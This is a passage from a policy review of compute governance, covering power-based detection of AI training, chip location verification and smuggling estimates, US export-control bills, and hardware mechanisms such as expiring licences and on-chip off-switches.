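### A probe on the power cable

A verifier who doesn't trust the counters can measure the chip's electricity use directly. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cable that powers one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They recorded 17 language models, with between 4 and 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training. Ten recordings of each model on each task gave 680 five-second traces. Ten recordings of each of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip,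 brought the total to 930.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier on language models it had not seen before, and it had to sort each trace into training, inference or non-AI work. It was right 97 per cent of the time, with a macro F1 score of 0.955. For each class, an F1 score combines the share of the classifier's identifications that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and the macro version averages the three scores with equal weight. Accuracy alone slightly overstates the classifier's performance, since 55 per cent of the traces were training and a program that always answered "training" would have scored 55 per cent.

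The clearest sign of training was the weight update, a short phase in which the chip mostly waits for memory and draws less power. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, and accuracy was still about 95 per cent when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold. A practical probe could therefore sample much more slowly than theirs.

The inference workload is the weakest part of the study's design. The models processed batches of text but never generated answers token by token, which is how a chatbot spends much of its time, so the results don't establish that the classifier would recognise ordinary chatbot traffic as inference. The study also covers only one physical chip. When tested on a disguise it had not encountered before, the classifier detected at least 99 per cent of training for three of the four disguises. For the fourth, it detected 48 to 88 per cent, or at least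 98 per cent with an extra rule written for that case.

Gargiulo and Kulp compare this with the June study, quoting 98.2 per cent as its average for unfamiliar disguises. That is the study's overall accuracy, and the right figure for comparison is 92 per cent. The probe still has the advantage that an operator can't falsify its readings by changing software, but the verifier needs physical access to the chip and probably somebody on site to guard the equipment.

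### One meter for a whole data centre

Metering the power supply to a whole building would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for signs of synchronised training in the building's power use. The chips draw a lot of power while they compute together, then less while they exchange results. They repeat this cycle about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate.

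The rhythm isn't perfectly steady, because every step waits for the slowest chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves that can follow a drifting signal. They divide a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measure how strongly each of 23 frequency bands stands out in each frame. A program then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

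V = (ΣL − λΣ|Δk|) / N

L is how much the chosen band stands out in a frame, Δk is the number of bands the path jumps between one frame and the next, N is the number of frames, and λ is the penalty per jump, set to 1. A real training rhythm gives a high score because a smooth path can follow it. In one example of inference, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training when that threshold was set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute recordings. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent when the rhythm was steady but only 23 per cent when it drifted by a typical 0.4 cycles per second. An ordinary meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent.

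All the power data came from a simulation. Its model of training uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with a real data centre. This matters because the false-alarm rate depends on what innocent work looks like, and some of it, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, can have a regular cycle much like training. Over a simulated day, the most effective way of disguising training escaped detection in 13 per cent of runs, but in a small real experiment it nearly doubled the compute needed for training.

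| Signal | What the verifier needs | Tested on | Result for undisguised work, unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster records | A cooperative provider | Records from one university cluster | 95% accuracy |
| Puzzle response times | Permission to run puzzles on the chip | Small tests with inference | Longer delays on busy chips |
| Chip counters | Readings the operator can't falsify | Machines with up to 8 GPUs | 98.2% accuracy (disguised runs included), 3.06% false alarms |
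| Current in one chip's cable | Its own probe next to the chip | One H200 | 97% accuracy |
| Power supply of a data centre | Its own meter at the site | Simulation | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms per five minutes |

The counters have the best evidence behind them, but an operator who owns the machine could falsify their readings. Methods that require less trust in the operator have so far been tested only at small scale, on a single chip, or in simulation.

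### How many false alarms a regulator can accept

A classifier that is accurate in an experiment can still produce mostly false alarms in use, because hidden training is presumably rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that a regulator checks 10,000 sites once each and that 10 of them are hiding a training run. A classifier with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured would catch all 10, or occasionally miss one. It would also flag 3.06 per cent of the other 9,990 sites, or about 306, so only about 3 per cent of the alarms would be genuine. In the experiment, 97 per cent were genuine because more than half of the recordings were of training.

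Repeated checks produce more false alarms. With 288 five-minute periods in a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per period produces nearly three false alarms per site per day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine evidence from many periods before raising an alarm, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent across the whole series of periods. In 2,000 simulated days without the hidden run, their test raised three false alarms, or 0.15 per cent, which is consistent with the target. At 0.1 per cent, the hypothetical regulator would get about 10 false alarms and up to 10 real ones, a manageable number to check.

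That calculation assumes that errors in different periods are independent. At a real site, a job that isn't training may run every night and look like training each time, so more observation would make the regulator more confident in the wrong conclusion. Kimpson and colleagues advise setting the threshold with data recorded at the site itself when it is known to be free of training. The regulator would then need another way to confirm that no training is happening while the data is recorded.

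The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. If the regulator only asks the operator for an explanation and job records, 306 unnecessary requests may be tolerable. If each alarm leads to an inspection and the regulator can handle 50 unnecessary ones, the rate has to be below about 0.5 per cent. An alarm that automatically cut off a company's chips would need a far lower rate than any of these studies has demonstrated on real equipment.

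Requiring both the counters and the building's meter to raise an alarm would reduce false alarms, leaving about three among the 10,000 sites if their errors were independent. Their errors are probably correlated, though, since a batch job with a regular cycle could set off false alarms in both.

### Training that is partly inference

Even a perfect classifier would not be enough to enforce a compute threshold. If a site is allowed to fine-tune small models, the classifier will detect those runs too, and the building's power use doesn't show which model each run belongs to or how large that model is. Inspectors could use the classifier to find suspicious chips, but they would still need something like Shavit's transcripts to establish what the chips had trained.

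Training and inference are also becoming harder to distinguish. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning can go into producing answers, so its power use could resemble that of inference for long periods even when the developer isn't hiding anything. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among their ordinary training workloads, although leading developers now rely on it heavily.

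## Tracking chips and verifying their location

Random inspections and power meters are useful only if the regulator knows where the chips are. Governments could track chips in three ways. A chip registry, one of the mechanisms in the 2024 report, lists who ought to have each chip and can also record where the owner says it is. Chain-of-custody records show who held the chip between the factory and the buyer. Location verification tests where the chip is now, or at least rules out some places it might be.

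The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how tracking chips differs from verifying their location. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Comparing import records with a physical count can reveal a gap of about 50,000 chips, but not where those chips are. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia has counted every one of its GPUs there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A location check on each chip would make this dispute much easier to settle.

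Better custody records would mostly help before delivery. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends certified distributors, approved shipping firms and digital waybills, which are harder to forge than paper ones. But a buyer can resell a chip a year later, so *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also recommends requiring owners to notify the US government when they re-export or transfer a controlled chip.

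### Export controls since 2022

Most of the demand for tracking comes from American export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth before the department restricted the H20 too, in April 2025. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the chip.

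The limit has since risen. By January 2026 the Trump administration had said it would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China, with 25 per cent going to the US government, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported. In early December 2026 officials could still license H200 sales case by case, but not sales of Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* adds that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences. A separate Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

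All of this assumes that someone can tell where a chip goes after its first sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls provide no way to check who uses a chip or to detect its diversion through a third country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, has one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*.

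### How many chips smugglers move

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China illegally that year. For 2024, CNAS estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10 per cent of the AI training capacity China acquired that year, though the range is 1 to 40 per cent.

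The 2024 figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for the unknowns, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. CNAS based the inputs on reporting by six news outlets. As a rough comparison, its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. They warn that these data are patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers can claim any stock they like.

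Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total AI compute. A chip more powerful than an H100 counts as more than one H100-equivalent, so the estimate isn't directly comparable with the CNAS count. In actual chips, Epoch AI's median is 169,000 for 2024 and 466,000 for 2024 and 2025 together.

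Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up reported diversions outside China and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It then multiplied the likely number of sellers inside China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The two results are close to each other and agree with the CNAS estimate, but they agree with CNAS partly because the second calculation borrows from the CNAS model.

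The detection rate is the biggest unknown. If journalists and investigators found 10 per cent of the smuggling, the true total is eight times what it would be if they found 80 per cent. Two cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions, and most of the allegations were still unproven in April 2026.

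The Supermicro case is the largest prosecution so far. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people, alleging that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that prosecutors say servers worth about $510 million went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and that the defendants deceived inspectors. By comparison, one case that ended in a plea deal involved 1,776 chips. There is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but much less evidence on whether the total is closer to 300,000 chips or a million.

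### What a fast reply proves

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains how a chip could prove roughly where it is without new hardware. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

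Light travels about a third slower in fibre-optic cable, so the limit is 1,000 kilometres if the signal went by cable. Brass and Aarne use the cable speed in an example with a server in Osaka. A message from the server takes 4.665 milliseconds each way to a data centre in Tokyo, so the chip must be within 933 kilometres of the server, which they take to rule out China. A message to Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds each way, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres, so a chip there could not show that it was outside China.

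If the regulator instead uses the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, the Tokyo chip's limit grows to 1,400 kilometres, just enough to include Shanghai. The regulator would then need another server closer to Tokyo to rule out Shanghai. Brass and Aarne applied the vacuum limit to real measurements and found that, more than half the time, the test might fail to confirm that a chip in a permitted place was there.

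A fast reply proves that a chip is close, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes and waits in queues. In the data that Brass and Aarne used, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds. That is slightly longer than the average between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. Brass and Aarne therefore treat a slow reply as a reason to investigate rather than as evidence of smuggling.

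A later design note with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests ways to reduce these failures. Each server would send about 20 messages and use the fastest reply, and the system would flag only chips that keep failing over hours or days. The servers would also measure delays between one another, over known distances, to learn how delay relates to distance in each region. The resulting estimates are tighter but no longer physically guaranteed. The learned relationship fits only about 95 per cent of the test measurements, so some chips will be farther away than it implies.

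GPS would be far more precise than the delay method, but it is easy to falsify and its signals are weak inside data centres. Brass and Aarne accept that a well-funded adversary could sometimes spoof the delay method too. They still expect it to deter companies that fear being caught, especially alongside a registry, because the owner would then have to fake a specific location.

### What the servers would cost

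Brass and Aarne think that a few dozen servers would be enough to check whether chips are outside restricted countries, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They tentatively estimate that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, 40 servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years, which is consistent with their total.

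More precise checks would need more servers. The design note cites one study that located devices in Europe to within about 100 kilometres using 80 servers, and another that achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. Running 450 servers for three years would cost roughly $3 million to $10 million. That is small compared with the annual BIS budget of $191 million, but it excludes the cost of staff to follow up failed checks. Countries close to China would need especially dense coverage, because a few hundred kilometres of uncertainty could leave it unclear whether a chip was in Taiwan or across the strait in mainland China.

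### Which chip replied

A timed reply locates whatever device sent it, so the server also has to verify that the device is the right chip. Modern AI chips can provide an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of their identity. But this works only while the chip's key stays secret, and an attacker who has the chip might be able to extract the key.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between them. A program makes the many processors inside a GPU race to update a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. Before the sale, somebody would record each chip's fingerprints for many different starting numbers. A server would later send the chip one of those numbers and compare the answer with the record, using a new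 number each time so that nobody could reuse an old answer.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 H200 chips rented from a cloud provider. They ran the program ten times on each chip for each of two starting numbers, 480 runs in all, and used eight of every ten runs as the record and two as the test. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing. Taking the better match from two runs raised accuracy to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that starts at 98.5 per cent.

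Even a perfect score on 24 chips is little evidence of how well the method would work on hundreds of thousands, where some fingerprints are likely to be much more alike. Tee and Happel also say somebody must check whether the fingerprints stay the same after transport, after a restart and at different temperatures.

Timing is a bigger problem. The program takes about 2.9 seconds, and the server can measure only the running time and the travel time combined. A 1 per cent variation in the running time is 29 milliseconds, long enough for light to travel 4,350 kilometres and back. A chip that is supposedly in Tokyo could then be almost anywhere in China. To keep the uncertainty below 500 kilometres, the running time would have to be predictable to within 3.3 milliseconds, or about 0.1 per cent.

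Tee and Happel recognise this problem, and add that it must be impossible to compute the fingerprint faster than expected. They do not report how much the running time varied. Their experiment therefore supports using fingerprints to identify a chip, but not yet to locate one.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms", which could include periodic location checks, before export. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location verification, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

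The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the committee's version did not force companies to add tracking technology or remote shut-off, that existing business practices could count as security mechanisms, and that the Commerce Secretary could waive some of the rules. In June the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, filed an amendment that would have the Commerce Department assess which mechanisms could reliably detect diversion and what they would cost (House Rules Committee, 2026).

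The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act. In early December congressional leaders agreed to keep it in the final text, along with a bill that would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and another on chipmaking equipment. The defence bill still had to pass, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

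The wording leaves open how chips must be tracked. Eastland describes a requirement for location tracking or "inventory monitoring". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and timed signals as the options in the draft. A company statement relies on the owner's word, and an inspection shows only where a chip was on one day. If the Commerce Department accepts these without timed signals, the law will produce something closer to a registry than to location verification.

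The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would instead pay people to report smuggling. Whistleblowers could receive 10 to 30 per cent of any fine their information leads to, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. CNAS thinks several of the known cases could each have led to penalties of over $200 million, so a whistleblower might receive $20 million to $60 million for a single tip. An employee can also explain who bought the chips and why, which location checks based on signal timing cannot show.

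### Nvidia's position and its software

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

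Nvidia's products support Foster's side. In December 2025 the company revealed software that estimates its GPUs' locations from response times, and in May 2026 it introduced the software to customers as Fleet Intelligence, a tool for managing large numbers of GPUs (Nvidia, 2026). The customer installs a program that reads data such as temperature, power use and location and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. The program cannot switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that the software would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

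In November 2026 Nvidia made the previously voluntary software a condition of official partner status for new cloud companies in Southeast Asia. On 30 November it announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts the software's coverage at more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number of chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in two years. Nvidia also plans inspections after delivery.

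The company has not said when the requirement starts, exactly how it will verify locations during government audits, or what happens to customers who refuse. TecnoAndroid also reports that the software's cryptographic proof of identity covers the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200.

### Whether tracking would work

Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, that smugglers could easily falsify or disable the signals, and that honest American companies would bear most of the cost. The first claim now looks weaker. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, cites working prototypes on H100 chips and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". Most proposals also don't require real-time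 tracking, only occasional confirmation that a chip isn't in a restricted country.

Someone falsifying a chip's location can't make a distant chip look close by sending the signal along a longer route, because that slows the reply. This doesn't stop every attack, but the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that even imperfect tracking makes smuggling harder. Its comparison with tracking pizzas and Ubers is less convincing, because drivers, unlike smugglers, usually want to be found. Brass and Aarne instead compare location verification to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through.

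A smuggler can also leave a chip offline or ignore the server. A missing reply is therefore evidence of smuggling only if a registry shows that the chip should have answered and most honest owners do answer. Suppose American companies have exported a million chips and 2 per cent of honestly held chips fail to reply. If smugglers took 140,000, the CNAS median estimate for 2024, and none of those replied, about 89 per cent of the silent chips would be smuggled. If smugglers took only 10,000, the low end of the CNAS range, the share would be about a third. Investigators could still look for customers with many silent chips, since a shipment of 2,000 that stops replying all at once is more suspicious than scattered failures.

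Hoefer's point about context is stronger. A GPU in Singapore has the same location whether it serves an American company or a customer with ties to China. Location checks can support export controls, but the November rule on remote access depends on cloud providers knowing their customers.

Hoefer and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy also warn that a mandatory location feature would give hackers something new to attack. The CAIS Action Fund replies that a software update adds no new hardware weakness. That is true, but software can have weaknesses too, and the risk depends on how much the feature can do. A program that only answers timed messages gives an attacker less to exploit than one that can also disable the chip.

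The Chip Security Act would apply to chips that companies export after its rules take effect, so it would do little about the several hundred thousand chips that Epoch AI estimates were already in China by the end of 2025.

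## Hardware-enabled mechanisms

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or around a chip that reports on, proves or limits how the chip's owner uses it. A simple example is signing a reply to a timed message. One circuit can serve all three purposes, such as a counter that tracks the chip's floating-point operations. The counter reports on use if the owner reads it and passes on the number. It provides a kind of proof if the chip signs the number with a key the owner can't copy, because an outsider can then check where the number came from. It limits use if the chip stops at a set figure, which also gives the owner a much stronger reason to interfere with the counter.

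### What chips already contain

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, argues that much of the necessary technology is already in wide use. Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the required features. Apple uses them to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone, Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many online games use them against cheating.

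Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* draws on a 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues to describe Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia fuses cryptographic keys into each chip at the factory. When the chip starts, a process called secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, the low-level code that runs the device. The chip can then produce an attestation of its identity and software. It also has performance counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory use, power and traffic to other chips.

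Nvidia designed the security features for cloud computing, where several customers share a provider's machines. A hospital that rents a GPU, for instance, wants to know that other customers can't read its patients' records. A regulator has a different problem, because the company that holds the chip may want to defeat the mechanism. Kulp and colleagues warn that the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The counters are an even weaker basis for such a mechanism, since engineers built them for debugging and left them accessible to firmware.

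### Licences that expire

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The licence expires by itself, so nobody has to send an "off" signal, which might never reach a disconnected machine. James Petrie described a version delivered by firmware update in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024). He thought existing chips with certain fairly common security features could potentially support it within a year.

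A licence can cover a period of time or an amount of computation. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving each chip a budget in FLOP. Once the budget is used up, the chip shuts down or slows severely until its owner gets an extension. In the RAND version, according to Ansari, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 per cent of its performance. At that level, 20,000 H100s would perform like about 200 and would need more than five years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

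The size of the budget is hard to choose because the licence limits how much each chip computes, while a regulatory threshold applies to the total computation that goes into one model. At the speed and utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume, an H100 performs about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. A cluster of 20,000 would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 20 days, when each chip had performed 5 × 10²⁰. A budget of that size would force a renewal before any training run on this cluster passed the threshold. But a cluster of 200,000 chips would pass it in two days, with nine-tenths of every chip's budget unused. Answering customers' questions would also use up the budget, even if the company trained nothing.

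### Limits on the size of a cluster

The "fixed set" in the RAND report is a version of the networking limit that Sastry and colleagues describe. Chips can communicate at full speed only within an authorised group, or pod. Ansari traces a similar proposal, which limits communication outside the pod to 1 gigabyte per second, to a request for comment from BIS. At that speed, sending a model with 10 billion parameters takes 20 seconds, 50 times as long as over a normal data-centre link. This would make conventional training extremely slow.

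The H100 already has fast links within a pod, but no chip enforces a limit on communication with chips outside the pod. Training methods that need less communication between chips make such a limit less useful, and Al Ramiah and colleagues call its long-term value "increasingly questionable". Ansari found no quantitative study of which limit would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate scientific computing.

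*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests encrypting the connections between chips. This could help an outsider verify which chips and network components form a cluster, and a regulator could also use it to limit how many chips connect. It also helps protect model weights from theft, so developers may want it anyway. Amazon, for example, was already working on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers.

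### A staged approach

Aarne, Fist and Withers expected the security of these mechanisms to improve in stages. Firmware updates would come first, tying a simple operating licence to the export licence for chips going to places with a high risk of diversion. The next chips would be tamper-evident, meaning that interference would leave lasting marks. That would be enough if inspectors could visit occasionally. Later generations would be harder to tamper with, so inspections would matter less.

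The central component is a security module on every high-end data-centre chip. It checks that the firmware is genuine and up to date, and that the chip has a current licence if the rules require one. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip. Because updates are forced, the manufacturer can repair flaws in the mechanism after selling the chip. Each stage of the plan is useful even if the next is never carried out, though the first relies on security features that Nvidia didn't build for this purpose.

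### Flexible guarantees

Firmware licences and networking limits each enforce one kind of rule. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called for a device that could enforce many kinds. It required that nobody be able to bypass the device without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed this into a fuller design, usually called flexHEG. The design places the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record, sign and encrypt it. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

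To prove that a training run stayed below a limit, each guarantee processor would count the computation on its own chip and send a signed total to the others. Together they would confirm that the sum was below the limit without revealing the exact figure, the data or the model. The processors need secure links to each other partly to avoid counting the same work twice.

FlexHEG devices can also enforce rules, such as requiring particular safety features in any model above a certain amount of compute. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of governments. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a device might have to install an update every three months or stop working. The device would then work like a licence that expires unless renewed, so its owner would depend on whoever approves the updates.

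Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare four ways to add these functions.

| Where the change is made | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In the chip or its circuit board | Best security and access to data | Takes years, needs the chip designer's help and can't cover existing chips |
| In an added or replaced part | Can cover existing chips | Easier to separate from the chip |
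| In firmware | Quick to deploy | Needs the manufacturer's signature and relies on existing security |
| In software on the host computer | Quickest, and open to outside developers | Relies on existing security |

They see the most promise in replacing the network card, because data passing between the chip and the rest of the cluster has to go through it. The guarantee processor could then check the chip's work without trusting the chip, and a company other than Nvidia might be able to build it.

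### Thousands of small off-switches

A single guarantee processor is also a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a small but essential job, such as directing data one way or another, and works as follows:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and sends it to the authority through the chip's owner.
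2. The authority signs the nonce. The signed version is a licence that only this block can use, and only once.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip's results become useless.

The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of a block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would use 4 × 10⁸ transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against physical attacks. But even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5 per cent of the chip's transistors, so chip space is not a serious objection.

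Running the system would be more of a burden. Petrie's calculations assume a million chips, each with 1,000 blocks that need two licences a day. The authority would have to sign two billion licences daily, or about 23,000 every second. Computers can do this, but every data centre would depend on the service. Because each allowance starts at zero when the chip is switched on, a site could not restart its chips after a power cut until new licences arrived. Petrie suggests licences that last for days and backup channels such as satellite links. The longer licences would help during a network failure but not after a power cut.

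The chips would also have to send out the nonces, which may worry the owners of data centres that are deliberately cut off from the internet. Petrie puts the amount of data at about 10 kilobytes. With 128-bit nonces, that is enough for roughly 600 blocks, and a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes.

### Slowing a chip without stopping it

An off-switch stops all work on a chip, including harmless work. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) explore a more gradual limit in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, using a simulation of Nvidia's A100. Cutting the chip's L2 cache, a fast memory that its processors share, to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80 per cent while a language model was processing a prompt, but had almost no effect while it was generating the answer. Making the cache respond more slowly had roughly the reverse pattern, reducing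 performance more during generation than during prompt processing.

An 80 per cent reduction makes a job take five times as long, which is mild compared with the hundredfold slowdown in the RAND design. The additional circuits would be negligible in size. But Ma and colleagues tested typical inference workloads, so the results don't show how well the method would slow training. They also leave others to decide when a chip should slow down and who may order it.

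### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari sorted twenty mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rated how close each was to practical use in April 2026 on a four-point scale. The scale condenses the nine technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe progress from a basic idea to a working system. Several mechanisms exist in more than one version, so the summary has 26 entries.

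| Readiness | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 8 | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | 7 | Location checks by software, chip registries, attestation with existing features |
| Requires research and development | 8 | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, flexHEG claims, off-switches |
| Speculative | 3 | Approval of training runs by several parties, networking limits inside chips |

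None of the eight entries that are ready now requires a new function inside the chip. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. A domestic regulator can often rely on a cloud provider's records, but rival states need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting each other's companies. Inspections are a partial exception, since they are possible today and have plenty of precedent in arms control. For counting operations, Ansari suggests adapting existing counters for domestic rules and developing sealed guarantee processors for treaties.

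Ansari rated each mechanism from published descriptions rather than tests, using its most advanced documented version and taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Unpublished prototypes therefore don't count, and a design could look more mature than it is if its inventors described it too generously. A few wrong ratings would not close the broad gap in maturity between billing records and off-switches, but the line between "near-term" and "requires research" is less certain.

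### Eight years or four

Aarne, Fist and Withers estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years. Adding 4 years for widespread deployment brings the total to between five and a half and eight years. A project that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that mechanisms built into the chip would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to cover the chips used at the frontier. This includes 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. The two estimates overlap, but Aarne contributed to both. Petrie and Aarne call their figure for design work rough because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules.

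The estimated replacement time relies on Epoch AI's data, which show the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubling every ten months. At that rate, chips made before the change would supply about 11 per cent of the total after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9, even if nobody retired any. If the total doubled only every 20 months, it would take 5.4 and 7.8 years to reach those shares.

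Older chips would become a small part of the total but would still be as fast as they are now. In 2032, 20,000 H100s will still need only about 20 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. That may hardly matter for a rule that follows the frontier, but a treaty with a fixed cap would have to require retrofitting, inspecting or retiring old chips.

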